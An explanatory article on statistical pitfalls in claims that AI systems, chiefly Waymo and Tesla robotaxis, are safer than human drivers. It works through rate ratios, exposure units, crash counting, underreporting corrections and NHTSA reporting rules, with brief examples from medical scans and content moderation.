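# Statistical pitfalls in claiming that an AI system is safer than the humans it replaces

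## What does the claim "safer than a human" compare?

Calling an AI system "safer than a human" is a statistical claim that less harm occurs, for the same amount of work, when the system does a job than when people do it. Robotaxi companies make this claim about driving, developers of medical software make it about reading scans, and social media companies make it about deciding which posts to take down. The claim can affect decisions such as whether a city admits driverless cars or a platform cuts its moderation staff.

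Every claim that an AI system is safer than a human has five parts, stated or implied. The outcome is the harmful event being counted, such as an injury crash or a missed cancer. The exposure is the amount of activity in which that event could have happened, such as miles driven or patients screened. The benchmark is the human rate used for comparison. The conditions are the circumstances in which the system may operate. For a self-driving car, these are the places, roads, weather and times that engineers call its operating domain. The period is the time over which the events were counted. Changing any of the five can change the result, even if the system behaves exactly as before.

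*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for AI systems already in use, and adds the process that produced the data. Regulators collect crash reports mainly to monitor incidents. Reports that serve this purpose well may still be a poor basis for comparing a machine's safety with a person's.

### How a crash count becomes "82% fewer"

The best-documented claim of this kind is about driving and comes from Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, although the car had no rider on some of them. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over that distance, and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

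Both figures are rates, meaning a number of outcomes divided by the exposure. (A driver with 2 crashes in 100,000 miles has a rate of 20 per million miles.) Dividing the system's rate by the benchmark gives the rate ratio:

0.67 ÷ 3.77 = 0.18

For every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars had about 18 over the same distance, a ratio of 0.18. Subtracting that ratio from 1 gives 0.82, the "82% fewer" in Waymo's headline. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean twice as many crashes.

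The same rates also yield a count. At 3.77 per million, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. At 0.67, Waymo's cars had about 182. The difference is the "841 fewer" that Waymo prints beside the percentage. Its other main headlines follow the same arithmetic:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
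|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The largest percentage reduction is based on the fewest crashes. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies that about 58 were expected and 3 happened, and chance can have a larger effect on numbers that small. The percentage also depends on which crashes are counted. Over the same miles, the reduction is 82% for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 95% for those in which the Waymo's own airbag did.

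The 82% claim is much narrower than "safer than a human". It covers crashes with a reported injury to anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault, and it excludes freeway driving. For the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, raises the figure to account for unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments are sensible, but they make the benchmark rate of 3.77 a modeled estimate, whereas Waymo's rate of 0.67 is close to a plain count.

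When Waymo announced the results on 24 September 2026, it made the stronger claim that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. According to a footnote, Waymo converted crashes to people by assuming at least one injured person per crash. That assumption doesn't fully justify "at least", because the number could be lower than 841 if the 182 crashes that did happen injured more people on average than human drivers' crashes do.

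The period covered also matters. In June, Waymo (2026) published figures for just over 220 million miles, through March, showing 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. The percentages had barely changed in the September figures, which were still Waymo's latest as of late November 2026. The estimate of injury crashes avoided rose from 707 to 841, mostly because the cars drove further, and a running total like this keeps growing even if the system never improves. The steady percentages are not independent confirmation either, because about four-fifths of the miles in the September figures were already in the June ones.

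### Chance and confounding

Crashes depend partly on luck, so a second fleet running identical software on identical streets would not have exactly the same number of crashes. A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data, allowing for that luck.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers read the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval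 from 0.25 to 0.40, or 60% to 75% fewer crashes per mile. The 95% means that if researchers could repeat the study many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true ratio.

That 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% mostly because Teoh and colleagues counted crashes of every severity that would merit a police report. When they looked at injury crashes alone, they found 81% fewer. So outside researchers, using an earlier period and a different method for handling unreported crashes, got nearly the same result as the company. They still had to take the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires operators to report it and the other companies publish little or none.

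A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If a benchmark includes the wrong crashes, more miles of driving data will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Confounding, a common source of error, distorts a comparison when something other than who does the task differs between the two sides and also affects harm. In driving, location is an obvious example. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Suppose a company ran robotaxis only in Phoenix, and they crashed exactly as often as Phoenix drivers do. If the company used San Francisco drivers as the benchmark, the ratio would be 1.95 ÷ 6.71 = 0.29, and it could claim 71% fewer injury crashes for a system no safer than the human drivers around it. Waymo avoids this error by matching places. It has not been able to match time of day because it lacks human mileage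 data by the hour, though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

### The same parts in medicine and moderation

Someone who reads medical scans can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, so claims about diagnosis need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader clears. If 10 women in a group of 1,000 have breast cancer, a sensitivity of 90% means finding 9 of them. A specificity of 90% means clearing 891 of the 990 healthy women and calling back the other 99 unnecessarily.

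In a typical claim, with numbers invented here, software finds 90% of cancers and radiologists find 80%. Missed cancers fall from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, a ratio of 0.5, so the developer can say that its software halves missed cancers. The outcome is a missed cancer, the exposure is patients who have cancer, and the benchmark is whichever radiologists took part. If the developer doesn't report specificity, a reader cannot tell whether the software also calls back many more healthy women.

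Claims about content moderation take the same form but usually include less detail. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement Meta gave to the *Guardian* that in its latest tests its newer AI systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" on average while finding 10 percent more actual violations. The two percentages roughly correspond to specificity and sensitivity, but the quoted statement includes no exposure, counts or interval. It is also unclear which humans Meta meant. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes two different baselines. The company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but deploys the AI only when it consistently beats current methods of enforcement. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often misread nuance, particularly in languages other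 than English. Both accounts could be true, because mistakes could fall by 13% on average and still rise in some languages.

### Three questions in one phrase

Even with a flawless comparison in hand, people can mean quite different things by "safer than a human".

The claim may mean that the system causes less harm than the humans now doing the job do on average. Waymo says it uses its crash data to make this comparison, which it calls the effect on the "status quo". Its benchmark therefore covers everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk or looking at a phone. This benchmark is sensible for a city that wants fewer injuries on its streets, because the injuries that drunk drivers cause are among those it wants to prevent.

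Or they may be asking whether the system would do better than a capable person on the same task. Teoh and colleagues distinguish how humans drive on average from how well a human could drive, and consider both legitimate subjects of research. The two comparisons can give opposite results. In an invented city, attentive drivers cover 90% of the miles and crash twice per million, while drunk or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and crash 22 times per million. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4 crashes per million miles. A system that crashes 3 times per million has 25% fewer crashes than the average but 50% more than an attentive driver. Replacing a cross-section of the city's drivers with this system would reduce crashes, but a sober, attentive driver who switched to it would face more crashes than before.

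Waymo's ratio of 0.18 leaves less room for a reversal like that, since attentive drivers would have to crash at under a fifth of the average rate to match it. Nobody has been able to calculate their crash rate directly, because there is no good record of how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. Waymo does use a model of an attentive driver when it tests how well its system avoids collisions. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reconstructions come closer to comparing humans and software on the same task, but a sample of crashes that humans had cannot include those that humans would have avoided and the software would not.

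Teoh and colleagues at IIHS caution that having lower crash rates than humans does not in itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo likewise writes that its crash comparisons do not aim to establish what a reasonable level of safety is. It makes that judgment before release, partly through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

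Part of the reason is that a crash rate exists only after the cars have driven the miles, so it could not have justified deploying them in the first place. A fleet with a low average crash rate can also have a particular fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A low rate across the whole fleet is little evidence that the car handled that street properly.

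There is still a serious case for using the human average as the standard. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying systems only marginally better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But the argument depends on the system being better than average, which is hard to establish when the improvement is marginal. If a company measures a 10% reduction in crashes against a benchmark that is 15% too high, its cars actually crash slightly more often than human drivers do. For the same kind of error to reverse Waymo's injury result, the benchmark would have to be more than five times the true human rate.

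## What should the harms be divided by?

Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's driverless Cybercab, in service for two months, had crashed eight times. That would be a terrible record for a fleet that had driven 50,000 miles but a good one over 5 million. Dividing crashes by exposure accounts for this difference, but exposure can be measured in several units, and the choice of unit can change whether the AI or the humans look safer.

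### Miles, trips, hours and vehicles

Almost all comparisons of crash rates divide by miles, partly because the US government estimates each year how far people drive in each urban area. But passengers care about trips, and a low crash rate per mile doesn't show whether a trip is safer. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

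In an invented city, 100 robotaxis drive 6 million miles in a year and have 24 injury crashes. In the same year, 500 private cars also drive 6 million miles and have 30 injury crashes. The robotaxis stay off freeways, so they average 15 miles an hour, compared with 20 for the private cars. A robotaxi drives 10 miles per trip, 7 with the passenger on the slower, longer route and 3 empty on the way to the next pickup. Someone driving their own car takes the freeway and makes the same trip in 6 miles.

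| Injury crashes per | Robotaxis | Private cars | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million hours | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Million miles | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Million trips | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 100 vehicles, per year | 24 | 6 | 4 |

The robotaxi company could truthfully advertise 20% fewer injury crashes per mile, even though its critics would be right that each trip is a third more likely to involve one.

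The right unit depends on the question. Miles suit a question about how well the system drives. A city that expects robotaxis to replace car journeys should also look at harms per trip, because moving people by robotaxi involves detours and empty miles. Hours are harder to defend, since a car can improve its hourly rate by driving slowly. Counting per vehicle is the worst choice for comparing robotaxis with private cars, because a robotaxi is in use all day. *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives an estimate of 1,000 Tesla robotaxis in October 2026. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, that month, they drove 558,000 driverless miles in their best week. That is about 560 miles per car, or about 29,000 miles a year at that pace, well beyond what a typical private car covers.

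(The same choice comes up outside driving. A platform can divide harmful posts by all posts or by all views, and a post that millions of people see counts very differently in the two.)

### Crashes or crashed vehicles

People who agree to divide by miles can still disagree about whether to count crashes or the vehicles involved in them. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That works out to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 vehicles in crashes, per million miles. Both are correct human averages, and a robotaxi company's critics or publicists could choose either.

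The vehicle-level figure of 3.3 is the right one to compare with a fleet's crash rate. Waymo explains why with two imaginary cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the operator also logs one crash in 100 miles, because the other car's miles aren't in its records. The robotaxi has the same crash rate as either human driver, but anyone who compares that rate with 0.5 will conclude that it crashes twice as often.

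With the 2022 figures, this mistake would make an average fleet look 78% worse than average. A fleet with 40% fewer crash involvements than human drivers would still look about 7% worse. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes but not the number of vehicles involved. Waymo avoids it by counting crashed vehicles in its benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

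Waymo gives two reasons not to count injured people per mile, even though people care about crashes because of the injuries. First, federal reports on automated vehicles give only the worst injury in each crash, so nobody can use them to count everyone who was hurt. Second, the rate would fall as a fleet grew, even if the cars drove no better, because more of the fleet's crashes would be between two of its own cars. For such a crash, the fleet's records contain one set of injured people but the miles of both cars.

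### Miles between crashes

Companies often report miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. Tesla, for example, estimates a US average by dividing total miles by the number of vehicles in collisions. Crashed vehicles are the right unit, and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles is equivalent to one every 304,000 miles. Problems arise when people subtract one miles-per-crash figure from another.

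Two automated driving systems can beat their human benchmarks by the same number of miles per crash but prevent different numbers of crashes over the same distance. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, researchers' recommendations for studies that compare automated vehicles with human drivers. One system goes 1 million miles per crash, and its human benchmark goes 750,000. Another goes 500,000 miles per crash, and its benchmark goes 250,000. Both differences are 250,000 miles, but the first system has 1 crash per million miles against its benchmark's 1.33, a 25% reduction, while the second has 2 against 4, a 50% reduction.

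Tesla's figures for Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, show how big the distortion can get. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives one crash per 6.69 million miles for the second quarter of 2025 and one per 6.36 million for the third. The increase amounts to one extra crash in about 130 million miles, but the drop of 330,000 miles per crash sounds alarming because it is more than the average American driver's distance between crashes.

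Averaging miles per crash can also mislead. If a car drives half its miles in a city at 100,000 miles per crash and half on highways at 900,000, the simple average is 500,000. The car actually averages 180,000 miles between crashes, because nine-tenths of its crashes happen in the city. Crashes per mile can be averaged in the ordinary way, and the rate is defined even when there have been no crashes.

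### Cars with nobody in them

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but a robotaxi on its way to a charger or a pickup often has nobody. The same collision can therefore be recorded as an injury crash for the human-driven car and as property damage for the robotaxi.

In the insurance institute's data, Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage (81%), compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied Waymos (55%). If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the occupied cars' did, roughly 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury, instead of 21. Scaling up Waymo's injury rate in proportion would shrink the 81% reduction in that study to about 74%.

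Waymo replies that an empty robotaxi can still hurt pedestrians and people in other cars, whose injuries count too. It also points out that a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is sitting there, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is strong evidence against empty seats explaining most of the injury result, because the airbag result should then have been much weaker. The airbag comparison doesn't rule out a modest effect, because airbag crashes are a different and generally more violent set of collisions.

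In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of automated driving systems (ADS) from several operators, Jang (2026) examined how empty seats affect crash severity. Federal crash reports have no field for occupancy, but the field for passengers' seat belt use includes an option for no passengers, which Jang used to identify empty cars. Of the crashes compared, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. For occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%. On those figures, empty seats account for about 42% of the gap in severity, though some of that may reflect differences in route, time of day and speed between paid and empty trips.

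The obvious remedy would be to compare only miles with a passenger aboard. Teoh and colleagues couldn't do this, because neither Waymo's mileage nor the human mileage is broken down by whether a passenger was present. But even if half of Waymo's miles were driven without a passenger, and all of its injury crashes were counted against the other half, its rate would double from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, which is still 64% below the benchmark of 3.77.

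Whether to correct for empty seats depends partly on what one wants to know. Teoh and colleagues call the effect a statistical bias, but accept that putting fewer people at risk may be a real public benefit, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

### Tesla's missing miles

Waymo's figures can be checked this way because it publishes its mileage. No national rule required Tesla to do the same, and by early 2026 it had released only occasional mileage totals for its robotaxis, so journalists estimated the rest.

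Gioino counted 14 crashes in Austin since the service began in June 2025. The robotaxis had driven about 700,000 paid miles by November and perhaps 800,000 by mid-January, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. The average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to Tesla's safety report, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often. They seemed to crash eight times as often if the average is instead 500,000 miles, a figure Gioino attributes to NHTSA. Electrek had earlier estimated nine times as often.

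The mileage is uncertain. Carscoops gives about 500,000 miles and nine crashes through November, while Gioino gives 700,000 miles through the same month. Nine crashes come to one every 56,000 miles on the lower figure and one every 78,000 on the higher. If "paid miles" means miles with a paying customer, both totals also leave out miles driven empty, although operators must report crashes in empty cars too.

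The benchmark of 500,000 miles has the wrong unit. The 2022 national data show about 540,000 miles per crash but only 304,000 per crashed vehicle. The benchmark therefore looks like a crash-level figure, but a fleet should be compared with the vehicle-level one. Changing only the unit lowers the ratio from nearly nine to about five.

The comparison also depends on which crashes count. Gioino's list includes two Teslas that backed into objects, one at 1 mile an hour and the other at 2. Few people would call the police about either crash, and the 500,000-mile benchmark covers only crashes that police recorded. Electrek acknowledged this and estimated that human drivers go about 200,000 miles between crashes of all kinds, which would make Tesla's crash rate three to four times theirs.

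Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the robotaxi crashes they examined from 2021 to 2024 might have led a reasonable person to call the police. If that share held for Tesla, its 14 crashes would shrink to about 3, or 3.8 per million miles. That would be about average, since the same study gives a rate of 3.48 for human drivers on Austin's surface streets in 2024. But the share is probably higher for Tesla, because federal regulators raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, days before its service opened, and the reports filed since then should include fewer minor crashes. If all 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, Tesla's rate would be five times the Austin figure. The data are consistent with any rate between these two.

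However, as Electrek noted, every car had a safety monitor on board during the early miles, whose job was to step in. The software alone would presumably have done worse.

The later figures are better, but both Tesla and its critics still mix up their denominators. In July 2026, Tesla said that customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis, 380,000 of them with no monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Compton (2026) reported the company's claim about those 380,000 miles in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, but the claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable". Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May, though those probably happened during the other 2.1 million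 miles. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, found no crashes without a monitor aboard in the federal filings before May, but three a month from May to July.

Motorhead's total through September is 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. The post describes a surge, from three crashes in July to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla's driverless mileage also surged, from 380,000 miles on 22 July to 1 million on 3 September and almost 2 million by the end of September. Spreading those miles evenly gives roughly 20 crashes per million miles in August and 6 in September, so the estimated rate fell by more than two-thirds between those months, even though September had twice as many crashes as July. With monthly counts this small, chance could account for much of the movement.

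Since October, Tesla has published its driverless mileage weekly. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item on the company's first driverless safety report, gives no injuries over 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) through 18 October, compared with nine injury crashes expected for human drivers. Motorhead's count includes a driverless crash before October that put someone in hospital, so the figure of no injuries may be wrong. One injury crash against nine expected would still be a good result, and it would be consistent with 12 reported crashes per million miles if most of those were minor. Neither figure validates the early estimates, because they covered different cars with a monitor on board.

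There is also some doubt about what counts as a driverless mile. In five of the crashes that Motorhead lists, a remote employee was driving the car. Three of those have happened since Tesla began removing its monitors. Tesla reported all five with its automated system engaged. Crashes that happen while a person is driving remotely are hard to use as evidence for or against the software, and so are the miles driven that way.

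### Crash types when there is no mileage

Jang's study needs no denominator such as mileage because it examines what kinds of crashes occurred, not how often. It can therefore include any operator that files federal reports. Jang collected 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, of which 828 occurred from 2021 to 2024, the period covered by a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, used the operators' descriptions to sort the incidents into the federal crash categories.

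Two differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition Jang used for a driverless car and for a crash serious enough to compare. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and so did single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole. Under Jang's main definition of a driverless car, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for turning crashes and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes.

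A type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total without becoming less frequent. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 20 single-vehicle crashes and 80 others, while a robotaxi fleet has 20 and 180. The single-vehicle share is half as large for the robotaxis, but they have just as many single-vehicle crashes and more than twice as many others. In Waymo's data, a share rose while the number of crashes fell. At human rates, its cars would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, about 17% of all their injury crashes. They actually had 88, which is about 48%. The number roughly halved, but someone who saw only the shares would suspect a problem with rear-end crashes.

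The shares also depend on when operators have their vehicles towed after a crash. Jang first counted a crash as severe if it caused a definite injury, set off an airbag or led to any vehicle being towed. Backing crashes then made up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. But operators often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is light. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the severe group.

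The language model's errors are another concern, since it agreed with the reports' coded fields on crash type only 74% of the time. It tended to overcount single-vehicle crashes, so the true difference for those is probably larger than reported. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the coded fields can't confirm which crashes were turning crashes, but the model would have to have missed more than half of them to erase the difference.

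Rear-end crashes allow an estimate that is closer to a rate. When two human drivers are in a rear-end crash, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the two roles are equally common. If robotaxis are struck roughly in proportion to how much they drive, the number of times other cars rear-end them can substitute for the missing mileage. Researchers call this quasi-induced exposure. Jang found that driverless cars struck another car 0.12 times for every time they were struck, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23.

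The weak point is the assumption about getting struck. If robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit from behind more often, the ratio will fall even if they run into other cars just as often. Teoh and colleagues had Waymo's mileage, and their results make that explanation unlikely for Waymo. Per mile, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones, though the interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Dividing Waymo's 2 striking crashes by its 13 struck crashes gives 0.15, close to Jang's figure, so the two methods roughly agree in the one fleet where both are available.

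The driverless crashes in Jang's comparison also come mostly from one fleet. Waymo accounts for 79% of those from 2021 to 2024, and for all but one if "driverless" excludes cars whose operator reported a remote human. Without Waymo, the striking ratio is 0.14, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The comparison period ends before Tesla's robotaxis took their first passengers in June 2025, so it excludes the fleet for which a method that doesn't need mileage would have been most useful in early 2026.

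## Are the same events counted on both sides?

Suppose a car rolls into the back of another at a red light and scratches its bumper. If both drivers are human, they may well drive off without reporting it, leaving no official record of the crash. Until at least June 2025, if the car in front was a robotaxi, its operator had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Even with accurate mileage, a comparison of crashes per mile is misleading if only one side's count includes such minor crashes.

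NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. Operators must report even an alleged crash that they have only read about in the news. Their cars' sensors also detect contact that a human driver might never notice. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour.

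Data on crashes between human drivers comes mainly from police reports. The law usually requires a report only when damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many drivers don't report even then, some because they fear a higher insurance premium. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

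Counting different events on each side can reverse a result. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS examined federal reports of 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.45 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these rates directly would suggest that Waymo's cars crash 83% more often than people do. When Teoh and colleagues removed the Waymo crashes too minor for a police report, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

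### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, made crash records for driverless cars more comparable to those for human drivers. Operators of driverless cars must still report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Other crashes now have a $1,000 damage threshold, below which operators must report only if their car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

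In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA said it wanted to filter out many of the minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. The automated vehicle was stationary in 429 of the 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Teoh and colleagues analyzed.

The change makes a fleet's reported crash rates before and after June 2025 hard to compare. The rate should fall at that point even if the cars drive as before. The share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi struck something should rise, because operators no longer report light collisions in which their car is struck but must still report those in which it strikes something. A reader who missed the amendment might conclude that the software had become more aggressive.

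IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's announcement of its study, notes that companies are still more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the order could threaten their business. Driverless cars also carry expensive sensors, so a minor collision that would do a few hundred dollars of damage to a private car can exceed the $1,000 threshold for a robotaxi.

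Several organizations asked NHTSA to change the order further, but in May 2026 the agency decided to keep it as it was. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, which is also why the agency doesn't ask for mileage. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation and may reconsider the details then.

### Scaling up the human count

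Researchers who want a fair comparison have to adjust the data themselves. In *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) make fifteen recommendations for doing so, which grew out of a meeting of researchers from universities, insurers and driverless car companies. They don't prescribe one method, but they ask researchers to make the two sides' crashes and miles compatible, document each step, and show how the result changes when an uncertain assumption changes. Where doubt remains, they recommend choosing the assumption that makes the automated system look worse, so that the study's estimate of its safety is a minimum.

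(Four of the checklist's fifteen authors work for Waymo, and two of the three authors of the IIHS study helped write it. The two organizations' results come from separate analyses, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had also developed their rules separately.)

One repair is to estimate the human crashes that the police never heard about and add them in. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain the other 68%, so the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68:

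1 ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 1.47

Waymo multiplies the human injury crash rate by this factor to get its benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the factor, the benchmark would be about 2.56. The table shows how Waymo's result through June 2026 would change if the true share of unreported crashes were different, with Waymo's own rate fixed at 0.67.

| Human injury crashes unreported | Factor | Benchmark, per million miles | Rate ratio | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
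|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.56 | 0.26 | 74% | 514 |
| 32% | 1.47 | 3.77 | 0.18 | 82% | 841 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.13 | 0.13 | 87% | 1,209 |

Correcting for unreported human crashes has little effect on the percentage reduction. Even if human drivers reported every injury crash, Waymo's cars would still have had about a quarter as many. The correction has a much larger effect on the estimated number of crashes avoided, accounting for 327 of the 841.

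If a system is only somewhat safer than people, the correction can determine whether it appears safer at all. Suppose a company measures 20% fewer injury crashes than a corrected human benchmark, a ratio of 0.8. Without the correction, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18, or 18% more crashes than human drivers. Any reduction smaller than 32% would likewise become an increase without the correction.

The 32% estimate is also uncertain. NHTSA's researchers combined police records, insurance data and a national telephone survey to produce it, and Waymo says this makes a confidence interval hard to calculate. Waymo therefore treats the factor of 1.47 as exact when it calculates the intervals it publishes for its injury results. It also acknowledges evidence that underreporting varies from place to place, so a national figure may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues point out that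 the method assumes the crashes people admit to in a survey but never reported to the police resemble the minor ones that robotaxi operators report.

That last assumption is a particular problem for damage-only crashes. If 60% go unreported, the reported count has to be multiplied by 2.5. Elsewhere on the same web page, Waymo cites the same NHTSA research but gives the share as 69.7%, which would raise the multiplier to 3.3. One of the figures is presumably a mistake. Adjusting the human rates in the IIHS study with the lower figure gives a little over 8 crashes of all kinds per million miles, about 10% more than Waymo's 7.45. The higher figure gives a human rate above 10, and Waymo's cars then appear to crash over a quarter less often.

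Neither result means much, because a telephone survey probably would not turn up contacts at under 1 mile an hour. Scanlon and colleagues cite an early Waymo study in which such contacts made up 48% of the company's crashes, and conclude that the result of the comparison depends heavily on where researchers set the lower limit for what counts as a crash.

### Counting only crashes that are hard to miss

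Another fix is to ignore minor crashes on both sides and compare only those that almost always leave a record. It is clear whether an airbag fired, and few people can simply drive away from a crash that sets one off. Waymo's reductions of 82% for airbag crashes and 95% for serious crashes involve no correction for underreporting.

The method assumes that the human and Waymo records are equally complete. The human records are probably slightly less complete, since some drivers must fail to report even an airbag crash, and nobody has estimated how many. But this error makes the human benchmark too low, which understates Waymo's advantage. The airbag result is therefore good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on the factor of 1.47.

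Comparing only more severe crashes leaves a smaller sample. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, but only 79 with an airbag deployment and about 3 with a serious injury or death. With so few serious crashes, missing police reports can affect the result. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If two crashes marked "unknown" both proved serious, there would be 5 serious crashes instead of 3, against about 58 expected, and the reduction would be 91% instead of 95%.

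Tows were the misleading outcome in Jang's data on backing crashes, though they may sound as clear-cut as airbag deployments. Scanlon and colleagues explain that even a light impact can damage a sensor that a driverless car needs to keep driving, so the car may have to be towed.

### Screening out the machine's minor crashes

Teoh and colleagues removed the robotaxi crashes that would not have been reported to the police if people had been driving, instead of scaling up the human crash counts.

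The analysis began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and because two companies sometimes had to report the same event. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for instance, both reported each of Cruise's crashes. Merging the duplicates left 977 incidents.

The three researchers then read the operators' descriptions and excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

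For each of these, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers generally judged that nobody would have called the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any case without that agreement until they settled it.

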